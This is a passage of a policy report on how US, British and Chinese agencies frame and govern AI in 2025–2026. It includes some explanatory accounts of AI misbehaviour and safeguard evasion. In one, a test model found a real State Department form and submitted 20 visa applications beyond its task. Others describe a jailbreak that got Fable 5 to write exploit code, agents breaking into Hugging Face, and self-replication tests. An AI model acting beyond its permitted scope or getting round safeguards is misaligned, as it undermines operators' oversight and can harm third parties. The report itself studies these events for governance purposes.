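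The next change followed a scandal involving Huang, who resigned on 12 November 2026 during a board investigation tied to reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. (The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Day's (2026) opinion article *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*.) International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for delaying restrictions on Megaspeed. Bessent said several leaders of the administration had long wanted the restrictions, but Commerce "has the pen".

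On 16 November the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. The scandal seems to have affected the timing more than any new argument about AI did.

Remote access may have mattered more than the licensed sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, a rate of nearly $10 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips.

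On 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that he expected no change in the H200 policy. The administration had thus adopted both versions of the asset argument. It would sell China an older chip and deny it the newest ones, including remote access to them.

### Publishing a model's weights

A widely used open-weight model can become a standard. Developers who start with an American model write software to suit it and may later pay for a larger one from the same company. An official who sees AI as an asset will therefore want American companies to publish good models, though not necessarily their best. One who sees AI as a weapon will object that a hostile intelligence service can download the same models and train away their refusals. Under the hazard frame, the main concern is that nobody can withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous,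 whereas a company that keeps its model on its own computers can correct a mistake or switch the model off.

The Trump administration took the first view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards, and let developers decide whether to publish their models. Biden's short-lived rule on model weights had also exempted open models.

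China has done better in this competition so far. About 70 percent of the models on Hugging Face that were adapted from other models are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. The figure counts models rather than users, so a hundred hobby projects count for more than one model that a large bank relies on. Still, it suggests that many developers now start with Chinese technology.

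American companies hold back even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes protecting companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The models would need to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones but still safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. It could narrow further as Chinese models improve, because the level at which a model becomes dangerous may not rise with them.

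By October 2026 at least one senior official sounded more worried. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that open models, once released into the "digital atmosphere", can serve good or "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable. "Digital atmosphere" suggests a release that nobody can take back, as in the hazard frame, and "nefarious" suggests hostile users. In the same interview, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said the United States had to stay ahead of them. At its first meeting, his group arranged a risk study and set up committees, but the reported remarks include no plan to restrict publication.

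Restricting only American open models would be hard to justify under any frame. Attackers could still download Chinese ones, and American companies would lose users. Defenders need open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found that frontier models wouldn't process its logs of the attack, because the request triggered their cybersecurity safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab’s Product Lead Thinks AGI is “Inevitable”* reports that Hugging Face instead ran an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own computers.

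The argument from irreversibility is strongest for a model that can do something no published model can. Withholding a model that only matches what people have already downloaded prevents little. Beijing may also become more cautious about open releases. The Trivium podcast suggests that a major security incident could change how China manages them.

### Staged releases of models that can hack

Companies have usually released their strongest hacking models to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, and offered the model only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. It limited the release to give them time to strengthen their defences. About 200 organisations had access by June, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

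On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, offered to the public, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

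OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

Officials who hold any of the frames can support a staged release, but they would disagree about who should get access first: American users, carefully vetted users in any country, or users across the countries that need to repair their software.

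### Why Washington suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

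The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

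Kessler explained the order at a House hearing in July. He said officials had evaluated how risky it would be to let the model spread, and denied that the order was based on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. His account is compatible with Anthropic's, and together they make the Amazon report the most likely trigger. In the answers reported, he didn't say what the evaluation found.

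Under the weapon frame, the order makes sense only if the jailbreak gave attackers something they didn't already have. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in the result. Officials may also have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, and reasonably preferred to stop access while they checked.

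Anthropic has since proposed that companies and governments judge a jailbreak by four criteria: how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find the technique. A shared scale could help officials decide when to act. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

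Nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. The order required a licence for a British hospital's security team but not for an American criminal. People who see AI as a shared hazard would object that the hospital lost a useful tool. Those who see AI as a strategic asset might object too, because foreign customers had learned how quickly the US government could cut off a product they relied on. National Law Review warned companies to check even automated systems that sent requests to the models, since foreign employees might be using them indirectly.

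The order's legal basis was unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that a particular export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by parties from countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

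Harvard Law Review also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. If a company shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer visiting California, the law treats the blueprint as exported to India. But if she asks Fable a question, she sees the answer and not the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that someone with enough answers can train a copy of the model by distillation. But the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable version from it.

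The administration had few better options because in 2025 it had withdrawn Biden's rule, which would have put some model weights on the export control list. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he said that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented". Engadget relays a Financial Times report that he also cited Anthropic's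 agreement to detect and address security risks.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government computing power for its tests and earlier access to important new models.

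Lutnick said publicly that the approval would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The government had therefore restricted the models for fear of misuse and justified their release partly by national advantage. Between the two decisions, the underlying model stayed the same but the filter around it and the company's promises changed, which suggests that officials were also bargaining for more influence over future releases.

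Kessler's testimony supports this reading. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the framework.

Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon is weak evidence that personal hostility led to the order, because a different department issued it and Kessler gave a different reason for it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, did support the order, saying that some things mattered more than a "pre-IPO valuation", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

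### The decisions compared

Asterisks mark two frames that recommend the same policy for different reasons. The last column lists influences that came from outside the frames.

| Decision | Asset frame | Weapon frame | Hazard frame | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell H200 chips to China | Sell to create dependence, or deny to protect the lead* | Deny, because nobody can check the use* | Sell only in return for inspections | Tariff revenue, Huang's lobbying, China's import limits |
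| Publish model weights | Publish, so that others build on American models | Withhold what would help attackers* | Withhold new abilities, because nobody can recall them* | Companies' fear of distillation |
| Release a hacking model in stages | Yes, so that American users benefit first* | Yes, so that attackers can't get it* | Yes, but include defenders abroad and test the model's own behaviour | Companies' own release decisions |
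| Suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 | No, because customers may leave* | Yes, if the jailbreak adds real danger | No, because foreign defenders lose access* | An export law that officials could use at once |

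## Which government agencies own AI policy and how each sees it

The Commerce Department could suspend foreign access to Fable 5 because it already ran American export controls. If the State Department had been in charge, its officials might first have called the allied governments whose hospitals would lose the model. Political scientists who study bureaucracies would expect this difference, because officials tend to see a new problem as one their own agency can solve.

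### "Where you stand depends on where you sit"

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, the American political scientist Graham Allison popularised the idea that a government's policy often results from bargaining among the heads of different organisations rather than from one considered choice. An old Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit", means that officials' jobs shape their opinions. Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that officials favour the frame that calls for their own agency's tools.

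An agency may favour a remedy it controls because it can then ask for more money and staff. Its officials may also sincerely prefer the tools they know. Someone who has licensed exports for 20 years knows what a licence can do and hears mostly from exporters, so she may think of licences first.

Allison's own case only partly supports the hypothesis. In October 1962 the American military chiefs wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, as the hypothesis predicts. But Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, preferred a naval blockade. He is only a partial exception, because a blockade is also a military tool. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents choose the heads of agencies and decide whom to listen to. If he is right, an agency's frame should change when a new president takes office, even if its powers stay the same.

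### Who holds which power in Washington

| Agency | Main powers that bear on AI | Usual frame |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Licenses exports of chips, software and technology; tests models by agreement | Asset, with the weapon frame for some exports |
| War | Buys and uses military AI; can exclude suppliers | Asset |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect secrets; the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Asset and weapon |
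| Energy | Controls nuclear-weapons secrets; runs the weapons laboratories | Asset, with the weapon frame for nuclear knowledge |
| State | Negotiates with other governments; licenses arms exports | Asset since 2025 |
| Treasury | Imposes sanctions; leads the screening of foreign investment | Weapon in its investment rules, asset in its secretary's speeches |
| Homeland Security | Can order civilian federal agencies to secure their computers | Hazard, as a weakness many organisations share |
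| White House science office | Advises the president and coordinates research; no power over companies | Asset |

Commerce's export bureau can stop a sale, but its testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute), can't demand a model or block a release. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre helps companies write voluntary standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities.

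The centre's officials often present this work as good for business. When they began developing standards for AI agents, they wanted American leadership in international standards and warned that companies might otherwise face "stunted adoption", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration ties AI exports standards financing to new global strategies*. This fits the hypothesis well, because Commerce exists to promote trade.

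Officials at the Department of War treat AI as equipment. In November 2026 the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 had already given this view legal form by requiring departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The White House also wants models from several suppliers and a reserve of outside AI experts, which is understandable after the quarrel with Anthropic.

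The NSA belongs to both the Department of War and the intelligence community. The intelligence agencies describe AI mainly as a contest with China in their annual threat assessment, but the NSA also has a newer job that fits the view of AI as a weapon. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

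The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and the other laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, along with the laboratories' supercomputers. Its nuclear security officials have worked with Anthropic on a filter to recognise dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, which fits the weapon frame. Its largest AI project, the Genesis Mission, fits the asset frame. President Trump ordered Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI for research, and 24 technology companies sent representatives to the first official meeting, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025).

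The State Department now spends much of its effort on AI exports, although the hazard frame might seem to suit diplomats better because it makes negotiation the remedy. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates loans and guarantees for the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). In March 2026 a State Department official co-chaired a working group on AI with the United Arab Emirates, which pays for AI infrastructure and invests in American AI companies (UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI acceleration working group deepens ironclad partnership* reproduces the announcement).

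The month before, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, led a delegation that included State and Commerce officials to a summit in India. There he argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His office can't regulate anyone, but it helped write the 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave other agencies more than 100 policy instructions.

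In October 2024, Treasury issued a rule that restricts American investment in Chinese companies developing certain AI systems, including some with military uses. Treasury treated AI as a possible weapon and chose its usual kind of remedy, a financial one, as Allison's readers would predict.

Homeland Security deals with weaknesses that many organisations share. The June order directs its secretary to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend their networks. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also describes a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix large numbers of software flaws. Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, coordinates it with Treasury and the NSA.

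### Britain

Authority over AI is more scattered in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 uses the asset frame, proposing more computing power and stronger British AI companies. The department also contains the AI Security Institute, whose researchers test frontier models for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities and for signs that people could lose control of them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers all these risks, combining the weapon and hazard frames. Like CAISI, the institute depends on companies' consent.

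The Ministry of Defence buys military AI and reviews whether new weapons are lawful. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, similar to Robert Work's network. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, mostly gives advice. In May 2025 its analysts predicted that AI would make hacking more effective over the next two years, and that organisations slow to strengthen their defences would become much easier targets. Like American cyber defenders, they described a shared weakness.

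The Foreign Office negotiates international agreements and has framed AI as a hazard. In July 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and argued that no country would escape its effects.

In Britain, AI testers and export officials work in different departments, whereas the American Commerce Department employs both. A British tester who found a dangerous gap in a model's safeguards would have to persuade another department to act, either the Department for Business and Trade, which issues export licences, or the Cabinet Office, which screens takeovers of AI companies on security grounds.

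### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China has more power over a public release than any of the American or British agencies. Under rules it issued with six other agencies in 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", but exempt AI that companies use only for research or internally. The regulator's main concern is political control, which none of the three frames covers well. But it also guided the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025, which discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control.

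The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, approves large investment projects and drafts the five-year plans. The latest plan includes an "AI+" programme, which shows that the commission prefers to frame AI as a strategic asset. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shares that preference. Its three-year action plan of 2017 set goals for Chinese AI products such as chips and smart vehicles. Companies must also report software flaws to the ministry.

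China's Foreign Ministry promotes the October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for cooperation on AI risks and objects to technological barriers against other countries. The initiative treats AI as a hazard, but it also serves China's interest in buying chips. In 2021 Chinese diplomats urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, had a different emphasis. The 2019 defence white paper warned that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that the Chinese military lagged behind the world's leading militaries.

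Public documents are a poor way to test the hypothesis in China, even though all this looks like strong support for it. The party leadership approves important documents, so the differences between them could be a deliberate division of labour, with diplomats reassuring foreigners while military officers prepare for war.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report.

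An intelligence chief has some obvious qualifications for this job. He sees secret reports on foreign AI programmes and is used to coordinating agencies that belong to other departments. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton called AI "both an opportunity and a threat" (WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). But he had run the intelligence community only since August, and his earlier career seems to explain the choice at least as well as his current office does. He had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. When he explained how AI oversight might work, he pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve, whose officials developed risk models with the industry (El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*).

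Clayton has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers.
- Emil Michael is the under secretary of war for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The June order had already told his office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

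None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two outsiders taking part are David Sacks, an investor and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

Under its charter, the task force examines risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. Its report to Trump must also discuss civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential harm of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One question raised in the charter is whether the law should require laboratories to report break-ins, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

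Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would still be mainly responsible for managing risk, and that the task force would look for better responses under existing law (Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). Clayton told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would help the country deal with the other risks.

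The task force has 120 days to report, counted from 15 October, when it adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. Trump can extend the work or give it to a permanent agency.

### A risk study by the president's science advisers

At that first meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first two fit the weapon frame if the danger comes from an attacker. The third is close to what other governments call loss of control, so the study officially includes the hazard frame, although the administration usually prefers to talk about winning.

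The choice of advisers, by contrast, suggests a focus on competitiveness. The administration set up the council to "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Sacks co-chairs the council with Kratsios, so he belongs to both the group that commissioned the study and the group that will write it.

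These people know the technology well, and a study without them might miss a lot. But some of them sell the products whose risks they are supposed to assess. Khlaaf and Myers West objected to companies judging their own risks, and that objection applies here, even though the government will decide what to do with the study's findings.

### Reporting incidents to the government

The task force's first test came from an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's test models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report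 Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

The task force's leaders responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. They put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system but didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. No published document shows what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

A day after the meeting, NIST (the standards agency that contains CAISI), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition covers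 a danger that the weapon frame leaves out. If a thief had used a stolen model to file those visa applications, the episode wouldn't count, because the thief would have directed it.

Most of the remedies are familiar from network security. The agencies tell companies to watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut the agent down, and strengthen its containment before they restart it. They also ask companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

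Other officials have continued to emphasise misuse. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The task force's stated purpose, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is to prevent misuse by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. Its focus on misuse rather than accidents is unsurprising, because prosecutors need a defendant.

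On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have independent board members review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

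### Cases that fit and cases that don't

Allison's hypothesis works best for agencies that have one main tool, such as prosecutors, who see crimes, and cyber defenders, who see weak networks. It works less well for Commerce, whose export bureau restricted chips under Biden to slow China's military, then approved large chip sales under Trump, although its powers had hardly changed. The State Department launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and three years later its officials were promoting exports at a summit where the United States rejected global governance. Krasner's objection explains both changes better, because the new president wanted different policies.

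Treasury Secretary Bessent leads talks with China on AI risk, although Treasury has no laboratory that tests models and no arms-control staff. He probably has the job because he already led the trade talks with Beijing and knew the people on the other side, which mattered more than Treasury's financial powers. He doesn't seem to have it because he worries more about AI than his colleagues do. In October he called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the laboratories had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

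Clayton's approach is also unusual for an intelligence director. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He told developers that if their product hacks websites, "you are responsible". Intelligence officers don't normally police American companies, but prosecutors and financial regulators do, and Clayton had been both. His main proposal, that companies should tell the government when something goes wrong, resembles the disclosure rules that the SEC enforces. It would also bring in information, which intelligence agencies want.

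The hypothesis seems more defensible in a narrower form, in which an agency's tools predict the remedies its officials propose better than the dangers they see. The NSA helped define an incident that involved no enemy, which is a real change of frame for an agency that spies on enemies, but it then recommended monitoring and containment, which it already knew how to do. Counting every job an official has held could rescue the broader hypothesis, but it would then explain almost any opinion, since most senior officials have held several jobs.

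### What changed when responsibility moved

The clearest change is in model testing. CAISI's evaluations were unclassified and covered biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, while the tests under the June order are classified and cover only hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of these tests and requires only that they consult Commerce. Classified testing lets intelligence officers compare a model with secret hacking tools, which CAISI's researchers probably couldn't do in an unclassified test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

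The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't say whether it would publish the document, which sets out the rules for taking part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

Unlike CAISI, the NSA has hackers who could use a model that finds software flaws, so it may want to use the same models it judges for danger. The American process for handling software flaws has the same conflict, but other departments have a vote in that process. CAISI is still involved in the work. It tested Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5 in June and helped write the October practices.

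The outsiders who advise the government on AI have changed too. In 2024 Homeland Security created an AI safety board to protect critical infrastructure. Its members included company heads such as Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, academics, and the leaders of three civil rights organisations, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and the 20 other leaders*. The outsiders named in reports on the new task force are an investor and a former secretary of state, though NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force plans to consult consumer and civil liberties groups. The old board could only advise, so civil rights groups may not have lost much power.

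Legal powers over developers have barely changed. The June order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences for AI models. Only Congress could give the task force lasting authority, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking it. Officials talk more about incidents now, but Clayton took over just after a summer of incidents, so it is hard to say how much of the new attention is due to the change of leadership.

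The next move could matter more, because the reporting system will need a permanent home. If it stays with Michael, some laboratories might hesitate to report their failures to a department that is a major customer and has already excluded one of them as a supply chain risk. American aviation officials dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which, unlike the regulator, can't take away their licences. NIST could do the same for AI, since it has no power to punish anyone, but laboratories would also have less to fear from it if they hid an incident.

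## From AI safety to AI security and dominance in the United States and Britain

At the start of 2025 the American and British governments each ran an AI Safety Institute that tested frontier models. By the summer both governments had removed "safety" from their institute's name. American officials were talking about dominance, and British ministers about growth and security. But a government can change its vocabulary without changing an institute's formal remit, and researchers can continue their old work under a new remit. The remits and the research are therefore better evidence of a change in policy than the vocabulary.

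### From January to July 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies training the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" a goal of American policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He left Biden's important memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, in place until June 2026, when he replaced it, even though Biden had issued it to carry out an instruction in the revoked order. The White House has wrongly claimed that Trump eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" immediately.

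In February, France hosted the third summit in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance told the audience in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised heavy regulation, especially in Europe, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

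The two governments seem to have refused to sign for different reasons. Vance's speech suggests the Americans disliked regulation and Chinese influence. A British spokesman complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security. Some people who feared catastrophic risks were unhappy with the summit too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a missed opportunity. So refusing to sign wasn't in itself a rejection of AI safety. Britain's explanation was also convenient, because signing would have separated it from a new American administration it wanted good relations with.

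Three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. In March, Wired reported that the American standards agency NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the outside research partners of the American AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security".

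The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. Its three parts covered innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on AI exports, bias in the government's AI tools, and data centres, as HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reported. In the plan, officials told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

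But the plan also contained much of what people had previously called AI safety. CAISI was to help test whether frontier models could assist with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers if they wanted to sell to federally funded researchers. The Pentagon's research agency was to lead a programme on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. The plan acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly, and raised the concern that this made the models hard to use in defence. It therefore gave a reason within the asset frame to pay for research that people who hold the hazard frame also want.

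### What the two institutes did under new names

Kyle said that the British institute's work wouldn't change. But the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and added a team to study, with the Home Office, how criminals use AI for purposes such as fraud and child abuse images. No act of Parliament defines the institute's job, so an announcement like this is about the closest it has to a formal remit.

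Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control. In April 2025 they published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers without permission. To do so, an agent would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights, then start a copy elsewhere and keep it running. The researchers broke these steps into 20 families of tasks and tested five models. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat.

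RepliBench is only moderate evidence of continuity, since the work must have started before the renaming. Later decisions are stronger evidence. In May the institute published a research agenda that included autonomous systems, alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and control (limiting the harm an AI can do if alignment fails). In July it announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute also continued to study how AI influences people's opinions, so the government hadn't removed every social question from its work.

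Under Biden, the American institute had a more detailed remit. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described it as focused on advanced AI and especially frontier models, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* notes that the institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers. Its voluntary tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", along with risks to civil rights where appropriate.

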